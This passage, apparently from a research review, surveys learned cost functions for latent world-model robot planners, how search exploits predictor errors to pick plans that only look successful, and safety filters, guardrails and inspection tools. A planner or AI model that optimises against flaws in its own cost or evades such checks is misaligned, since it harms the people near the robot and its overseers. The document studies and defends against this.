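c(z, g) = (1 / (256 · 1280)) · Σ_i Σ_j (z_ij − g_ij)².

Every patch has the same weight, whether it shows the ball that has to move or empty floor. In DotWall, one of the two test environments, the ball must go through a doorway to reach the other room.

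The added network, called an adapter, transforms each patch of the prediction and of the goal before the planner takes the difference. At first it changes nothing, so the planner starts with the raw cost. Training then uses pairs of images from trips that reached the goal, on the assumption that the later image in a pair is closer to success. The penalty for a pair is

max(0, m + c(later) − c(earlier)),

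where m is a margin. If m is 0.1 and the adapter gives the earlier image a cost of 0.50 and the later one 0.55, the penalty is 0.15. It disappears once the later image is cheaper by at least 0.1.

The planner needs successful trips to learn from, but with the raw cost it often fails when the goal is far away. The researchers began with starting positions near each goal, where the raw cost works well, and widened the area in eight stages. After each round of trips, they retrained the adapter and used it for the next round. In DotWall, this took 6,121 trips towards 12 goals, and 5,721 of the trips succeeded.

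On 50 new test cases in DotWall, the number of successes rose from 27 with the raw cost to 49 with the adapter. Most of the gain came from the 25 cases where the goal was in the other room, where successes rose from 6 to 24. In PointMaze, a U-shaped maze, successes rose from 41 to 48 out of 50. The starts, goals, world model and search were the same for both costs, so the DotWall result clearly passes the third test.

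Mylonas and Spyropoulos also moved the wall and doorway without retraining the adapter, and computed its cost for 688 positions of the ball in each of 16 cases. They checked how often the cost ordered two positions correctly by walking distance. When both positions were across the wall from the goal, the raw cost ordered 48.5% of pairs correctly, no better than chance, and the adapted cost 77.1%. This is a good version of the second test, finding what the cost ranks best, although a ball's position is only two numbers. They expect the number of starting positions they need to grow quickly in tasks with more dimensions. They did not test whether the planner succeeds in the new layouts.

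The adapter learns an order, while the 2022 critic learns an amount. An adapter cost of 0.4 doesn't indicate how many steps remain, which makes it hard to weigh against a guardrail. The adapter's only outside target is a signal that a trip succeeded. If every successful trip had crossed a flower bed, the adapter would learn to assign lower costs to positions in the bed than to positions in front of it.

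The adapter also helps produce some of its own training data. When a trip fails, the training procedure uses the current adapter to rank the images by how close they came to successful routes. An early error in the adapter could therefore affect later training data, though the results suggest that this did little harm in these two mazes.

### S-JEPA: scoring how likely the goal is

The model in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, called S-JEPA, needs neither a success signal nor a separately trained cost. Its researchers train the predictor to remove noise. They take the embedding of the frame that followed some actions, mix it with random noise, and train the network to recover the clean embedding from the noisy one, the current situation and the actions. To score a plan, the planner puts the goal g in place of the real future:

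E(a | g) = Σ_τ λ_τ · average of ‖f(g_τ, τ | c, a) − g‖².

Here g_τ is the goal with noise at level τ, f is the network, c is the current situation, a is the plan and λ_τ is a weight. If the plan tends to lead to the goal, the network can restore the goal well and the energy is low.

With suitable weights over all noise levels, half the sum is an upper bound on −log p(g | c, a), apart from a constant that is the same for every plan. Minimising the sum therefore favours plans that make the goal likely. The planner in the main experiments uses only two noise levels and one random draw at each. On a sample of plans, its ranking had a 0.97 correlation with the ranking from a much fuller calculation.

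#### Why distance is a special case

At very high noise, the noisy goal contains no information about the goal. The best output is then the average of all the futures the plan might lead to, and the energy becomes the squared distance from that average to the goal, which is the cost DINO-WM uses.

An average can mislead when the future is uncertain. Suppose the goal is position 10. Plan A relies on a door that is open half the time, ending at 10 if it is open and at 0 if it is closed. Plan B always stops at 7.

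| Noise | Output for plan A | Squared error | Output for plan B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 5 | 25 | 7 | 9 |
| Moderate (noisy goal reads 9.6) | about 10 | about 0 | 7 | 9 |

At very high noise, the planner chooses plan B, which never reaches the goal. At moderate noise, 9.6 is enough to identify which of plan A's two futures is relevant, so the planner chooses A.

The researchers tested such a case with a wall that has two doors, only one of which is open, and a planner that can't observe which. S-JEPA reached the goal in 86% of attempts. The same network succeeded in 42% when the planner used only the high-noise energy, and DINO-WM succeeded in 38%. When the planner could rely on one door being open, both ways of using S-JEPA succeeded in 90%.

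Whether plan A is better depends on what happens at position 0. If the agent waits outside a closed door there, A is a good gamble. If 0 is the bottom of a staircase, B is better. The moderate-noise energy for A is about zero in both cases because it measures only the chance of reaching the goal. Averaging the cost over possible futures, as LeCun suggests, gives A a cost of 50 and B a cost of 9. Neither formula includes the harm of falling, but they treat risk in opposite ways, and the people who pick the noise levels may not realise that they are also choosing how to treat risk.

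S-JEPA also saves time by scoring a plan without predicting the states it passes through. In PointMaze, it matched DINO-WM's perfect score in 9 minutes instead of 145. But LeCun's guardrails are costs on predicted states, so a designer who wanted them would have to predict those states as well and give up some of the speed.

#### From an instruction to a goal

S-JEPA handles a written instruction by putting an embedding of the text where the actions normally go. The network then generates the embedding of a plausible end state, which the planner uses as the goal. The network learned to do this from the 1% of its training recordings that have a written description.

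The main test was CALVIN, in which a simulated robot arm works at a table with blocks, a drawer and a slider. The results table gives success rates over 1,011 tasks for predictors trained to predict half a second or two seconds ahead.

| Cost | Goal | 0.5 seconds | 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictor, latent distance | Image | 27% | 31% |
| S-JEPA, high-noise energy only | Image | 32% | not given |
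| S-JEPA, full energy | Image | 46% | 57% |
| S-JEPA, full energy | Instruction | 52% | 63% |

The paper's main comparison, 63% against 31%, changes both the kind of goal and the cost. When both sides use image goals, the comparison is 57% against 31%, which is still a large gain. The difference between 32% and 46% is the best evidence on the third test, because only the noise levels in the cost changed.

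Describing the goal in a sentence works better than supplying a picture of the result. The researchers attribute this to the network generating an end state it estimates is reachable, while a picture fixes details the planner can't control. The drawback is that the network now chooses those details, and a person has no photograph to check.

On a real arm, S-JEPA completed 85 of 100 trials when given a goal image and 94 when given an instruction, compared with 60 for latent distance with a goal image. The energy also served as a warning when the object in the goal image was missing from the table. No plan had a low energy, and the arm stayed still in all ten trials.

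S-JEPA performs worse when the search is stronger. The researchers applied the same energy to an existing navigation model without retraining it. The average path error was 1.12 with one round of search, 1.31 with three rounds, and 1.52 when the plan was refined by gradients. More search found actions unlike the training data, where the energy was low for reasons unrelated to the goal. After the researchers added a penalty for unusual actions, the errors for three rounds and for gradients fell to 1.08 and 1.10. On this second test, the lowest-energy plans are therefore trustworthy only near familiar actions, and the penalty mattered more than the likelihood theory.

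### Scores from a video-language model

In *Grounded World Model*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) use a frozen network to score how well a predicted future matches a written instruction. Other researchers had trained this network to find videos that match a text. It has an encoder for video and a readout that turns encoded video or text into a single embedding. Li and colleagues train only a predictor, which takes the current image and a planned movement and predicts the encoder's output for the resulting video. The readout embeds this prediction and the instruction, and the cost is the negative cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which is lowest when they point in the same direction.

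Training the predictor uses no instructions or success labels. The frozen model alone determines what counts as "the object made of paper". In a simulated test with unfamiliar pictures and instructions, the planner completed 87% of 288 tasks. Ten policies that map images and instructions directly to actions averaged 22% after training on the same demonstrations. These policies moved competently but often chose the wrong object.

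On a real arm, the planner completed 55 of 60 picking and placing tasks. In a realistic simulation, it completed all 70 trials, while V-JEPA 2-AC, which used a goal image to choose from the same kind of candidate movements, completed 25.

An auditor can read a sentence more easily than 327,680 numbers, but can learn little from it about how the network will score a scene. Li and colleagues tested the scoring separately by replacing the predictions with the real futures. They kept the instruction and the formula the same and changed only the network. The planner completed 93% of the 288 tasks with the original network, 33% with a smaller model from the same family, and none with Perception Encoder, another network that matches images to text.

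*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* also reports that Perception Encoder gave almost no useful guidance. Even with a perfect simulator making the predictions, planning with it succeeded in 6% of attempts in one environment and none in another. The paper's method instead learns from 10,000 demonstrations with written instructions. It turns an instruction into five intermediate goals and rewards a plan for passing near each. In a grid world with deadly water, it succeeded in 84% of attempts at one distance, compared with 30% for a policy trained to copy the same demonstrations. The planner has no cost for water, but it tends to avoid water because the intermediate goals follow the routes of demonstrators who avoided it.

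The cost in this system comes from a frozen network that scores scenes, which is what Byrnes worried about in LeCun's social cost terms. The arm chose among only 16 movements at a time, so the search put little optimization pressure on the network. A separate motion planner had already removed movements with predicted collisions, so this part of the robot's safety was outside the cost. The candidates did not depend on the instruction, so changing the instruction could change the choice only through the cost, and the system passes the third test. The second test remains unresolved, because the network's ranking of 16 sensible movements does not show what it would rank highest among millions of strange ones.

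*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement, in which a small network turns the current latent state and a sentence into a goal embedding, and the usual distance to that embedding serves as the cost. With one sentence for each stage of a pushing task, the planner pushed in only about a quarter of attempts, about as often as a planner that had the goal image.

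### LeWAM: a policy proposes and a distance chooses

Much larger gains are possible without changing the cost formula. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder, a predictor and a policy together. The policy learns to imitate the actions in the recordings. During planning, the policy proposes several action sequences for the goal image, and the predictor predicts where each one leads. The planner adjusts the sequences by gradient descent to reduce the squared distance between the predicted outcome and the goal's embedding, with a small penalty for moving far from the proposals. It then picks the sequence with the smallest distance.

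Average success on tasks with a lot of contact between objects rose from 28.6% with LeWorldModel to 89.7% with LeWAM. On four tasks with goals 100 steps away, it rose from 10.9% to 46.2%, and on a task where two arms pass an object between them, it rose from 2.8% to 83.3%. Planning was about 32 times as fast because the search began with sensible actions instead of random ones.

Most of the success came from the policy, which averaged 86.7% on four tasks by itself and 91.5% with planning. Planning added 13.4 points on Push-T, 0.7 points on a puzzle with buttons, and nothing on Cube, where the policy already succeeded every time. In LeCun's terms, the policy is Mode-1, which proposes actions, and planning is Mode-2, which improves them.

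That is a poor result on the third test. The robot does respond to a new goal image, but the policy also receives the image, so the response doesn't show that the cost controls the robot's behavior. If designers added a guardrail to the cost, the planner could reject a bad proposal only when the policy had also offered a better one or a few small adjustments could fix it. On physical robots, Fu and colleagues ran the policy without planning, so the cost did not influence those actions.

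Training the policy also changes the latent space in which the planner measures distance. Fu and colleagues tested this by removing the policy and planning with the cross-entropy method, using the same cost formula as LeWorldModel. Success on Cube was 86.0%, compared with 63.8% for LeWorldModel, but on Push-T it was 84.0%, compared with 92.4%. Some of the Cube gain may come from better predictions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the distance itself improved.

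*Skill-JEPA* (2026) changes only the actions the planner can choose from. It replaces single actions with short sequences that resemble the training data, which raised average success on goals 80 steps away from 42% to 62%. Skill-JEPA and LeWAM both give reason to doubt that the cost causes every failure on distant goals. You et al. found that a better distance fixed most of these failures in TwoRoom, but in other tasks the planner may never have evaluated a good plan.

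### What the learned costs answer to

The designs differ most in the last column of this table.

| Design | What the network learns to predict | Training data | Fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's critic | Later intrinsic cost | States in the agent's memory | The hard-wired intrinsic cost |
| Destrade and colleagues | Discounted steps to the goal | Random movement | A cost of 1 per step short of the goal |
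| Mylonas and Spyropoulos | Which of two images is nearer success | The planner's own trips | Whether a trip reached the goal |
| S-JEPA | A clean embedding of the future | Recorded robot movements | The frame that really followed |
| Li and colleagues | The encoding of a future video | Recorded robot movements | The video that really followed |
| LeWAM | The next embedding and the recorded action | Recorded robot movements | The frame and action in the recording |

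In the last three rows, the target is a fact about what happened, and people's wishes enter through the goal, the frozen readout or the choice of recordings. None of the five systems has a hard-wired cost for force, heat, damage or closeness to people.

A network is harder to read than a one-line distance, but the distance already depended on an encoder that nobody can read. A plain distance also guarantees that the cost is zero only at the goal's embedding. The adapter can map two different embeddings to the same output, so a wrong outcome might also get a cost of zero. The frozen readout doesn't even guarantee that a successful outcome gets the best score. Better rankings of ordinary outcomes make the planner more likely to do what its users want in ordinary situations, but they are weaker evidence that it will rank unusual outcomes correctly, because the training data seldom contain them.

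The rule in Destrade and colleagues' method is the nearest thing here to an intrinsic cost. It is fixed, a person can read it, and the method trains a forecast from it, but it covers only reaching the goal. Designers could add more. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 4 steps across a flower bed or 10 steps around it. A penalty of 8 for entering the bed would make the totals 12 and 10 without discounting, and the trained distance would come to favour the longer route. The designers would need recordings of robots entering the bed, with labels for when they did. They would also have to retrain the encoder and the predictor whenever they changed the penalty, whereas with a separate guardrail term they could change one number and plan again.

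## 2025 to 2026: planners that exploit errors, latent safety constraints and inspection tools

Byrnes argued in 2023 that a planner's search would find plans that score well only because of an error. Since December 2025, several groups have measured how often this happens in latent planners. Others have tried to add the safety constraints that goal-image planners lack.

### Why a low average error is not enough

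Suppose a predictor is accurate for 99 plans in 100. For the remaining plan, it predicts that the robot will end exactly at its goal, when the robot would actually end nine metres away. The predictor's average error over random plans is only nine centimetres. However, a planner that samples ten plans has about a 10% chance of drawing a bad one, and with 300 samples the chance rises to 95%. A planner that draws a bad plan will choose it unless an accurate prediction also gives a cost of zero.

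*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that how far a planner's choice falls short of the best plan depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers. If no gap exceeds ε, the chosen plan's true cost is at most 2ε above the best plan's, because the prediction can be ε too low for the chosen plan and ε too high for the best. A wider search may find a better plan, but it may also include one with a larger gap.

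Ordinary training doesn't target this gap. It lowers the average error on recorded actions, but a planner has to compare actions that nobody recorded, as *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) points out. The errors can also lie close to the training data. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) took 10,000 recorded steps from each environment and searched near each recorded action for a different action with a lower prediction error. In several combinations of model and environment, the search often found one. Running these alternatives in the simulator gave different outcomes from the recorded ones, so a planner with the recorded outcome as its goal would rank the wrong action above the recorded one.

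### Gradient planners

LeCun's preferred search method adjusts the actions by following the slope of the predicted cost, and it can follow that slope into an error. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured this with DINO-WM. They ran each plan in a simulator, encoded the final state as z_real, and computed

Δ = ‖z_real − z_goal‖² − ‖ẑ_T − z_goal‖².

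A large positive Δ means the plan is worse than the model predicts. In a maze task, gradient descent steadily lowered the predicted cost but not the real one, so Δ kept growing. With the cross-entropy method, Δ stayed close to zero.

They tried two remedies. In the first, they ran the planner's own action sequences in the simulator and trained the predictor on what really happened. The other remedy needs no simulator. For each recorded step, it finds the small changes δ to the latent state and the action that most increase the prediction error, and then trains the predictor f to reduce that error:

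min_f max_δ ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z_next‖².

The table gives success rates with replanning.

| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, trained on simulator corrections | Gradient, adversarial training | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

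The corrections helped surprisingly little, given that they identify exactly where the predictor's errors are. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone will not fix gradient planning. Their plots of the predicted cost on Push-T support this conclusion. Adversarial training smoothed the cost surface and widened the valley around the best action, while the corrections hardly changed the surface.

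Adversarial training changes the action but keeps the recorded next state as the target. This makes the predictor less sensitive to small changes in an action without teaching it their effects. That removes false dips in the cost, but it could also remove real differences that a delicate task depends on. Agrawal and colleagues found that large perturbations can make planning worse.

Both terms in Δ use the same encoder and the same distance, so Δ measures only prediction errors. The TwoRoom planner in You et al. often failed even when a simulator made its predictions. Δ would be zero in those cases, even though minimizing the cost led the agent into a wall.

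### More search, worse plans

The cross-entropy method is also vulnerable. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran single searches of 30 iterations with released models and executed the current plan after every iteration. The last column of the table shows the share of problems that an earlier plan solved but the final plan did not.

| Model and task | Success at the best iteration | Success after 30 iterations | Solved problems lost |
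|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 56% | 39% | 52% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | 68% | 64% | 16% |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | 80% | 77% | 7% |

The predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 over the same searches. When the search on Wall ran for 60 iterations, the success rate dropped to 28%.

They tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, some using MPPI, a sampling method that averages candidate plans and gives more weight to those with lower cost. Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. DINO-WM with the cross-entropy method lost none in PointMaze, where Agrawal and colleagues measured Δ. This may be why the method looked so robust there.

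The usual benchmarks hide much of this. The standard test on Wall stops each search after ten iterations and lets the agent plan again, and success is 88% after two plans. Planning again can correct an error that sends a dot to the wrong side of a room, but not one that causes permanent damage, such as breaking a glass.

On Wall, the errors came mostly from a mistake in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The predictor learned both rates, so it predicted only half the change in position that an action causes, and the planner chose actions that were too large. The mistake did not show up in the validation loss. After Tian, Wen and Li fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose from 39% to 82% and the share of lost problems fell to 5%.

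This is good evidence for Byrnes's concern that search finds errors, but it doesn't show that more search always hurts. Tripling the number of candidates per iteration gave 45% on Wall and 59% on Cube, neither significantly different from before. The failures were also ordinary, such as a dropped cube, not the strange, high-scoring situations Byrnes described.

The rule for picking the final plan matters too. The cross-entropy method returns the average of its best samples, which tends to cancel their extremes. Yin and colleagues also tested a planner that executes the single sample with the lowest predicted cost. When each sampled action lasted five steps, 35% of this planner's movements on Push-T were outside the range of the training data. Its median predicted cost was 0.132, but the median cost it reached was 0.535. With the same kind of actions, the cross-entropy method had a median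 predicted cost of 0.075 and reached a median cost of 0.081.

#### Detecting and repairing bad plans

Tian, Wen and Li tested several scores that could be used to reject plans with unusual-looking predictions. None exceeded 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 separates failing plans from successful ones perfectly. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, and the distance from the predicted outcome to the nearest training example scored below 0.5 on both. The planner has already selected plans whose predicted outcomes look successful, so those outcomes give little warning of failure.

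Their repair compares the prediction with the actions that are supposed to cause it. They train a small network to look at two successive latent states and estimate the total of the five actions between them. It estimates only the total because different sequences can lead to the same place: left then right ends where right then left does. During planning, the cost becomes

c = ĉ + λ · r,

where ĉ is the predicted cost and r is the average squared difference between the planned totals and the totals that the network estimates. Suppose a plan contains a total movement of 8, but the predicted states look like a movement of 4. The penalty for that block is (8 − 4)² = 16. A consistent plan has a penalty close to zero.

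The world model and the search stayed the same, and planning took at most 3.1% longer. Success after 30 iterations rose from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube. With MPPI and the world model from Terver and colleagues' 2025 study, it rose from 56% to 94% on Wall. The check did not help planners that already had few bad plans. With the same world model, success on Push-T fell from 67% to 52%, so the researchers recommend testing a planner first and adding the check only if it fails.

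The repair is also evidence on the third test of an auditable objective, since changing only the cost changed what the planner did. But the repair addresses only prediction errors. If the plan really would take the agent to a position against the wall, and the latent distance gives that position a low cost, the penalty is small because the actions and the predicted states agree.

### Filters that override unsafe actions

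A plan can reach its goal exactly as predicted and still cause a spill on the way. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a safety filter for such failures, which are easy to recognise in an image but hard to define with a formula.

People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier ℓ learns to give failed latent states a negative value. That alone is too late, because by the time the sweets are on the table nothing can be done. A second network therefore estimates the worst value of ℓ that lies ahead if the robot does its best to stay safe:

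V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(f(z, a)) },

where f is the predictor. A cart rolling towards a ledge shows the difference. Let ℓ be the cart's distance from the edge in metres, negative once it has gone over. Braking lowers its speed by one metre per step before each move.

| Distance from the edge | Speed | ℓ now | Distance after each step of full braking | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2, 1, 1 | 1 |
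| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0, −1, −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the cart is still on solid ground and the classifier gives it a positive value, but no action can prevent failure, so the filter has to intervene earlier. Before each action, the filter predicts the next latent state. If V at that state is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the robot takes the action that keeps V as high as possible.

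V also covers harm that occurs after a plan ends, which LeCun's guardrails do not. In the 2022 design's terms, ℓ is a frozen intrinsic cost and V is a critic that forecasts it, though the filter blocks actions instead of adding a term to the total cost. ℓ and V are trained networks, so both generalisation problems that Byrnes described apply.

#### Results on robots

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that has to avoid an obstacle. Using images, the filter kept the car safe from 240 of the 250 starting positions where a crash was avoidable. A similar filter that received the car's exact position did so from 246.

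In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. Its policy had been trained on a reward with a penalty for toppling, but it knocked over a block in 36% of 50 trials. The penalty was only one term in a sum, so it did not rule out violations. With the filter, the rate fell to 20%, and the arm finished the task in all the other trials. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier reacted only at step 28, when they had fallen.

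A real Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The filter used DINO-WM as its world model, trained on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movement, 150 of careful lifting and 150 of spills. A deliberately bad policy, trained on demonstrations with a sealed bag, spilled sweets in about 11 of 15 lifts. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15, and in three of those it spilled only one. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the filter still failed in about a quarter of lifts, so it does not yet guarantee safety. It did not interfere with a good policy.

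The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. The researchers suggest that it failed because the predictor had never learned how a stiffer bag moves, even though the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags. The filter also needs recordings of the failures it is meant to prevent, which are acceptable to collect when the failure is spilled sweets but not when it is an injury.

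#### Adding uncertainty

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show what can happen without such recordings. They trained a world model on images of a car that never entered one of two forbidden areas. When given actions that would take the car into that area, the model predicted that the car would jump back out to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction would let the car drive in.

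Their remedy trains several predictors from different starting points and uses their disagreement u as a measure of uncertainty. A transition counts as a failure if the classifier rejects it or if u exceeds a limit ε:

margin = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

with κ a positive constant. They measure disagreement about the present state and action, because the predicted state on its own may look perfectly ordinary. That agrees with what Tian, Wen and Li later found when they tried to detect bad plans from their predicted outcomes. Seo and colleagues tested the filter in simulation and on a Franka arm, including a game of Jenga that a person played by remote control, and report that it reliably steers the robot back to safe, familiar actions.

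They use held-out recordings to set ε so that a chosen share of familiar transitions stays below it. This limits false alarms but not missed hazards, because several predictors trained on the same recordings can all make the same wrong prediction.

### Guardrails in JEPA planners

The filters above protected a human operator or a separate policy, not a planner that minimises a latent cost. Few studies have yet tested guardrails inside JEPA planners. The clearest test is in *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026), which used LeWorldModel to park simulated vehicles.

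They score safety entirely outside the latent space. One added network translates predicted latent states into the vehicle's movement in physical units, and another marks the unsafe parts of the current camera image. They then use ordinary formulas to check for collisions, for leaving the workspace and for jackknifing, which happens when a trailer folds towards the vehicle pulling it.

The planner also allows for errors in the predicted movement. Suppose the designers want 90% reliability and have 99 test trips. They record the largest prediction error on each trip and take the 90th smallest of these, say 12 cm. The planner then treats the vehicle as if it could be anywhere within 12 cm of its predicted position, so a plan that passes 10 cm from a wall fails the check. If a plan has no safe continuation, a backup procedure stops the vehicle.

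The shield reduced the share of tractor-trailer trials with a constraint violation from 34.4% to zero and raised the parking success rate from 60.4% to 82.3%. With the shield, there were no violations in 288 trials across all three settings, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%.

This is the best result so far for something like LeCun's guardrails, and an engineer can understand much of its objective, such as "at least 12 cm from the wall", more easily than a latent distance. But people had to supply the vehicle's true position in the training data and a map of the unsafe areas in each image. The second network also couldn't work from LeWorldModel's usual single list of 192 numbers, so Kim and colleagues gave it the encoder's separate outputs for each image patch, which the planner normally discards. The network uses only the current image, so the method assumes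 that nothing hazardous moves while the plan is running.

The 90% figure holds for a trip drawn in the same way as the test trips, not for every candidate that the planner examines. If each of 300 candidates independently had a 10% chance of a larger error, about 30 of them would have one, and the planner might choose a plan because its error made it look safe. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Running the search for longer and executing the plan after each iteration, as Tian, Wen and Li did, would show whether the limitation affects planning in practice.

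Another approach puts the safety constraint back into the planner's total cost. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), on safe control with latent world models, includes a baseline planner that adds a cost for moving away from a bank of safe latent states. The researchers built the bank by removing every state that failed an exact collision check, so the added cost covers only collisions. *Towards Safe World Models* lists what such a cost can leave out: excessive force, spills, dropped objects, and moving too close to people.

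### What inspection tools can show

These experiments mostly judge a cost by what the robot does. Researchers also look inside the models, but their findings are easy to overinterpret. An inspection tool may show that the latent state contains some information, that the cost uses it, or that the plan depends on it.

#### Probes

Maes and colleagues trained linear and more flexible probes to estimate physical quantities on Push-T. The table gives the correlations between the estimates and the true values.

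| Quantity | LeWorldModel, linear | LeWorldModel, flexible | PLDM, linear | PLDM, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc position | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.955 | 0.993 |
| Block position | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| Block angle | 0.902 | 0.990 | 0.745 | 0.972 |

Both models clearly encode the block's angle, though a linear probe recovers it much less accurately from PLDM. A probe shows only whether a quantity can be recovered. As the example of the arm and the angle showed, a quantity that is easy to recover can still have almost no weight in the cost.

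Fu and colleagues trained LeWAM on Push-T with and without SIGReg, the regulariser against collapse. Linear probes explained 90% of the variation in the object's state with SIGReg and 88% without it, but planning raised the policy's success rate by 14.7 percentage points with SIGReg and only 2.7 without it. The predictor changed along with the latent space, so the cost may not explain the whole difference, but the probe scores did not reveal it. Probes are more useful for finding complete failures. When Fu and colleagues removed SIGReg from LeWorldModel, every probe on Push-T scored zero.

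An accurate probe doesn't necessarily make a good cost either. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) trained two small networks on a reproduction of LeWorldModel for TwoRoom. One estimated positions, and its distances had a correlation of 0.99 with the true distances. The other learned only how many frames separate two images, and its correlation was 0.82. The planner did better with the second network, which raised the cost of crossing the dividing wall by 24%, while the usual squared latent distance lowered it by 4%.

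#### Decoders

Maes and colleagues recovered whole scenes from LeWorldModel's 192-number representation, using a decoder trained afterwards. In predicted sequences on Cube, the decoded images kept the layout of the scene but lost details such as the angle of the gripper. A guardrail on how a robot holds a knife would need such details. They may be missing from the predicted representations, or a better decoder might recover them.

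The opposite mistake, approving a bad plan, is more dangerous. A decoder shows what the model predicts, and for a bad plan the model predicts success. In the tests by Tian, Wen and Li, the predicted end of almost every failing plan was as close to the training data as a real image is. A person who looked only at the final decoded image would have approved these plans. The whole sequence is more informative, because in Seo and colleagues' example it would show a car jumping across the map.

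#### Plots of the energy

Researchers can test whether the cost depends on a quantity by varying that quantity and recomputing the cost. The V-JEPA 2-AC landscape does this for gripper movements. Singh did it for distance in TwoRoom and found that the cost stops rising at about 80 units from the goal and falls beyond about 120, so a distant agent can lower its cost by moving even further away. A probe would not have revealed this, because the embedding does encode position.

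A plot covers only the quantities someone chose to vary, usually one or two. If the predictor supplies the states, the plotted costs are also predictions. Plotting the real cost beside the predicted one, as Tian, Wen and Li did for each iteration of their search, shows where the two differ.

#### Surprise tests

A surprise test compares the model's prediction with the next camera frame. Maes and colleagues edited recordings from TwoRoom, Push-T and Cube so that an object suddenly jumped to a random place or changed colour. The prediction error rose significantly after jumps in all three environments. After colour changes, the rise was smaller and not significant.

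This shows that the predictor has learned that objects don't jump. The test never computes the cost, so it provides no evidence about it. The weak response to colour probably helps with pushing blocks, but it would be a drawback if the colour of a warning lamp mattered. Surprise is also limited as an alarm because it comes after the robot has acted. If the robot's first movement turned out twice as large as predicted, the robot could stop only after making it.

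#### Changing something and planning again

None of these tools shows that a plan depends on what the tool finds. Showing that requires the third test of an auditable objective. An auditor could move the cup in the goal image and check whether the arm follows, or raise the penalty for closeness to a person and check whether the path bends. Such tests cover only the situations that the auditor tries, and a changed plan may still not have the outcome the model predicts. The experiments that found the most serious errors all compared predictions with actual outcomes over many plans, including failed ones. This comparison is easy in a simulator, but for a robot that works near people, it would first require a simulator that models the relevant accidents accurately, or a safe way to stage them.
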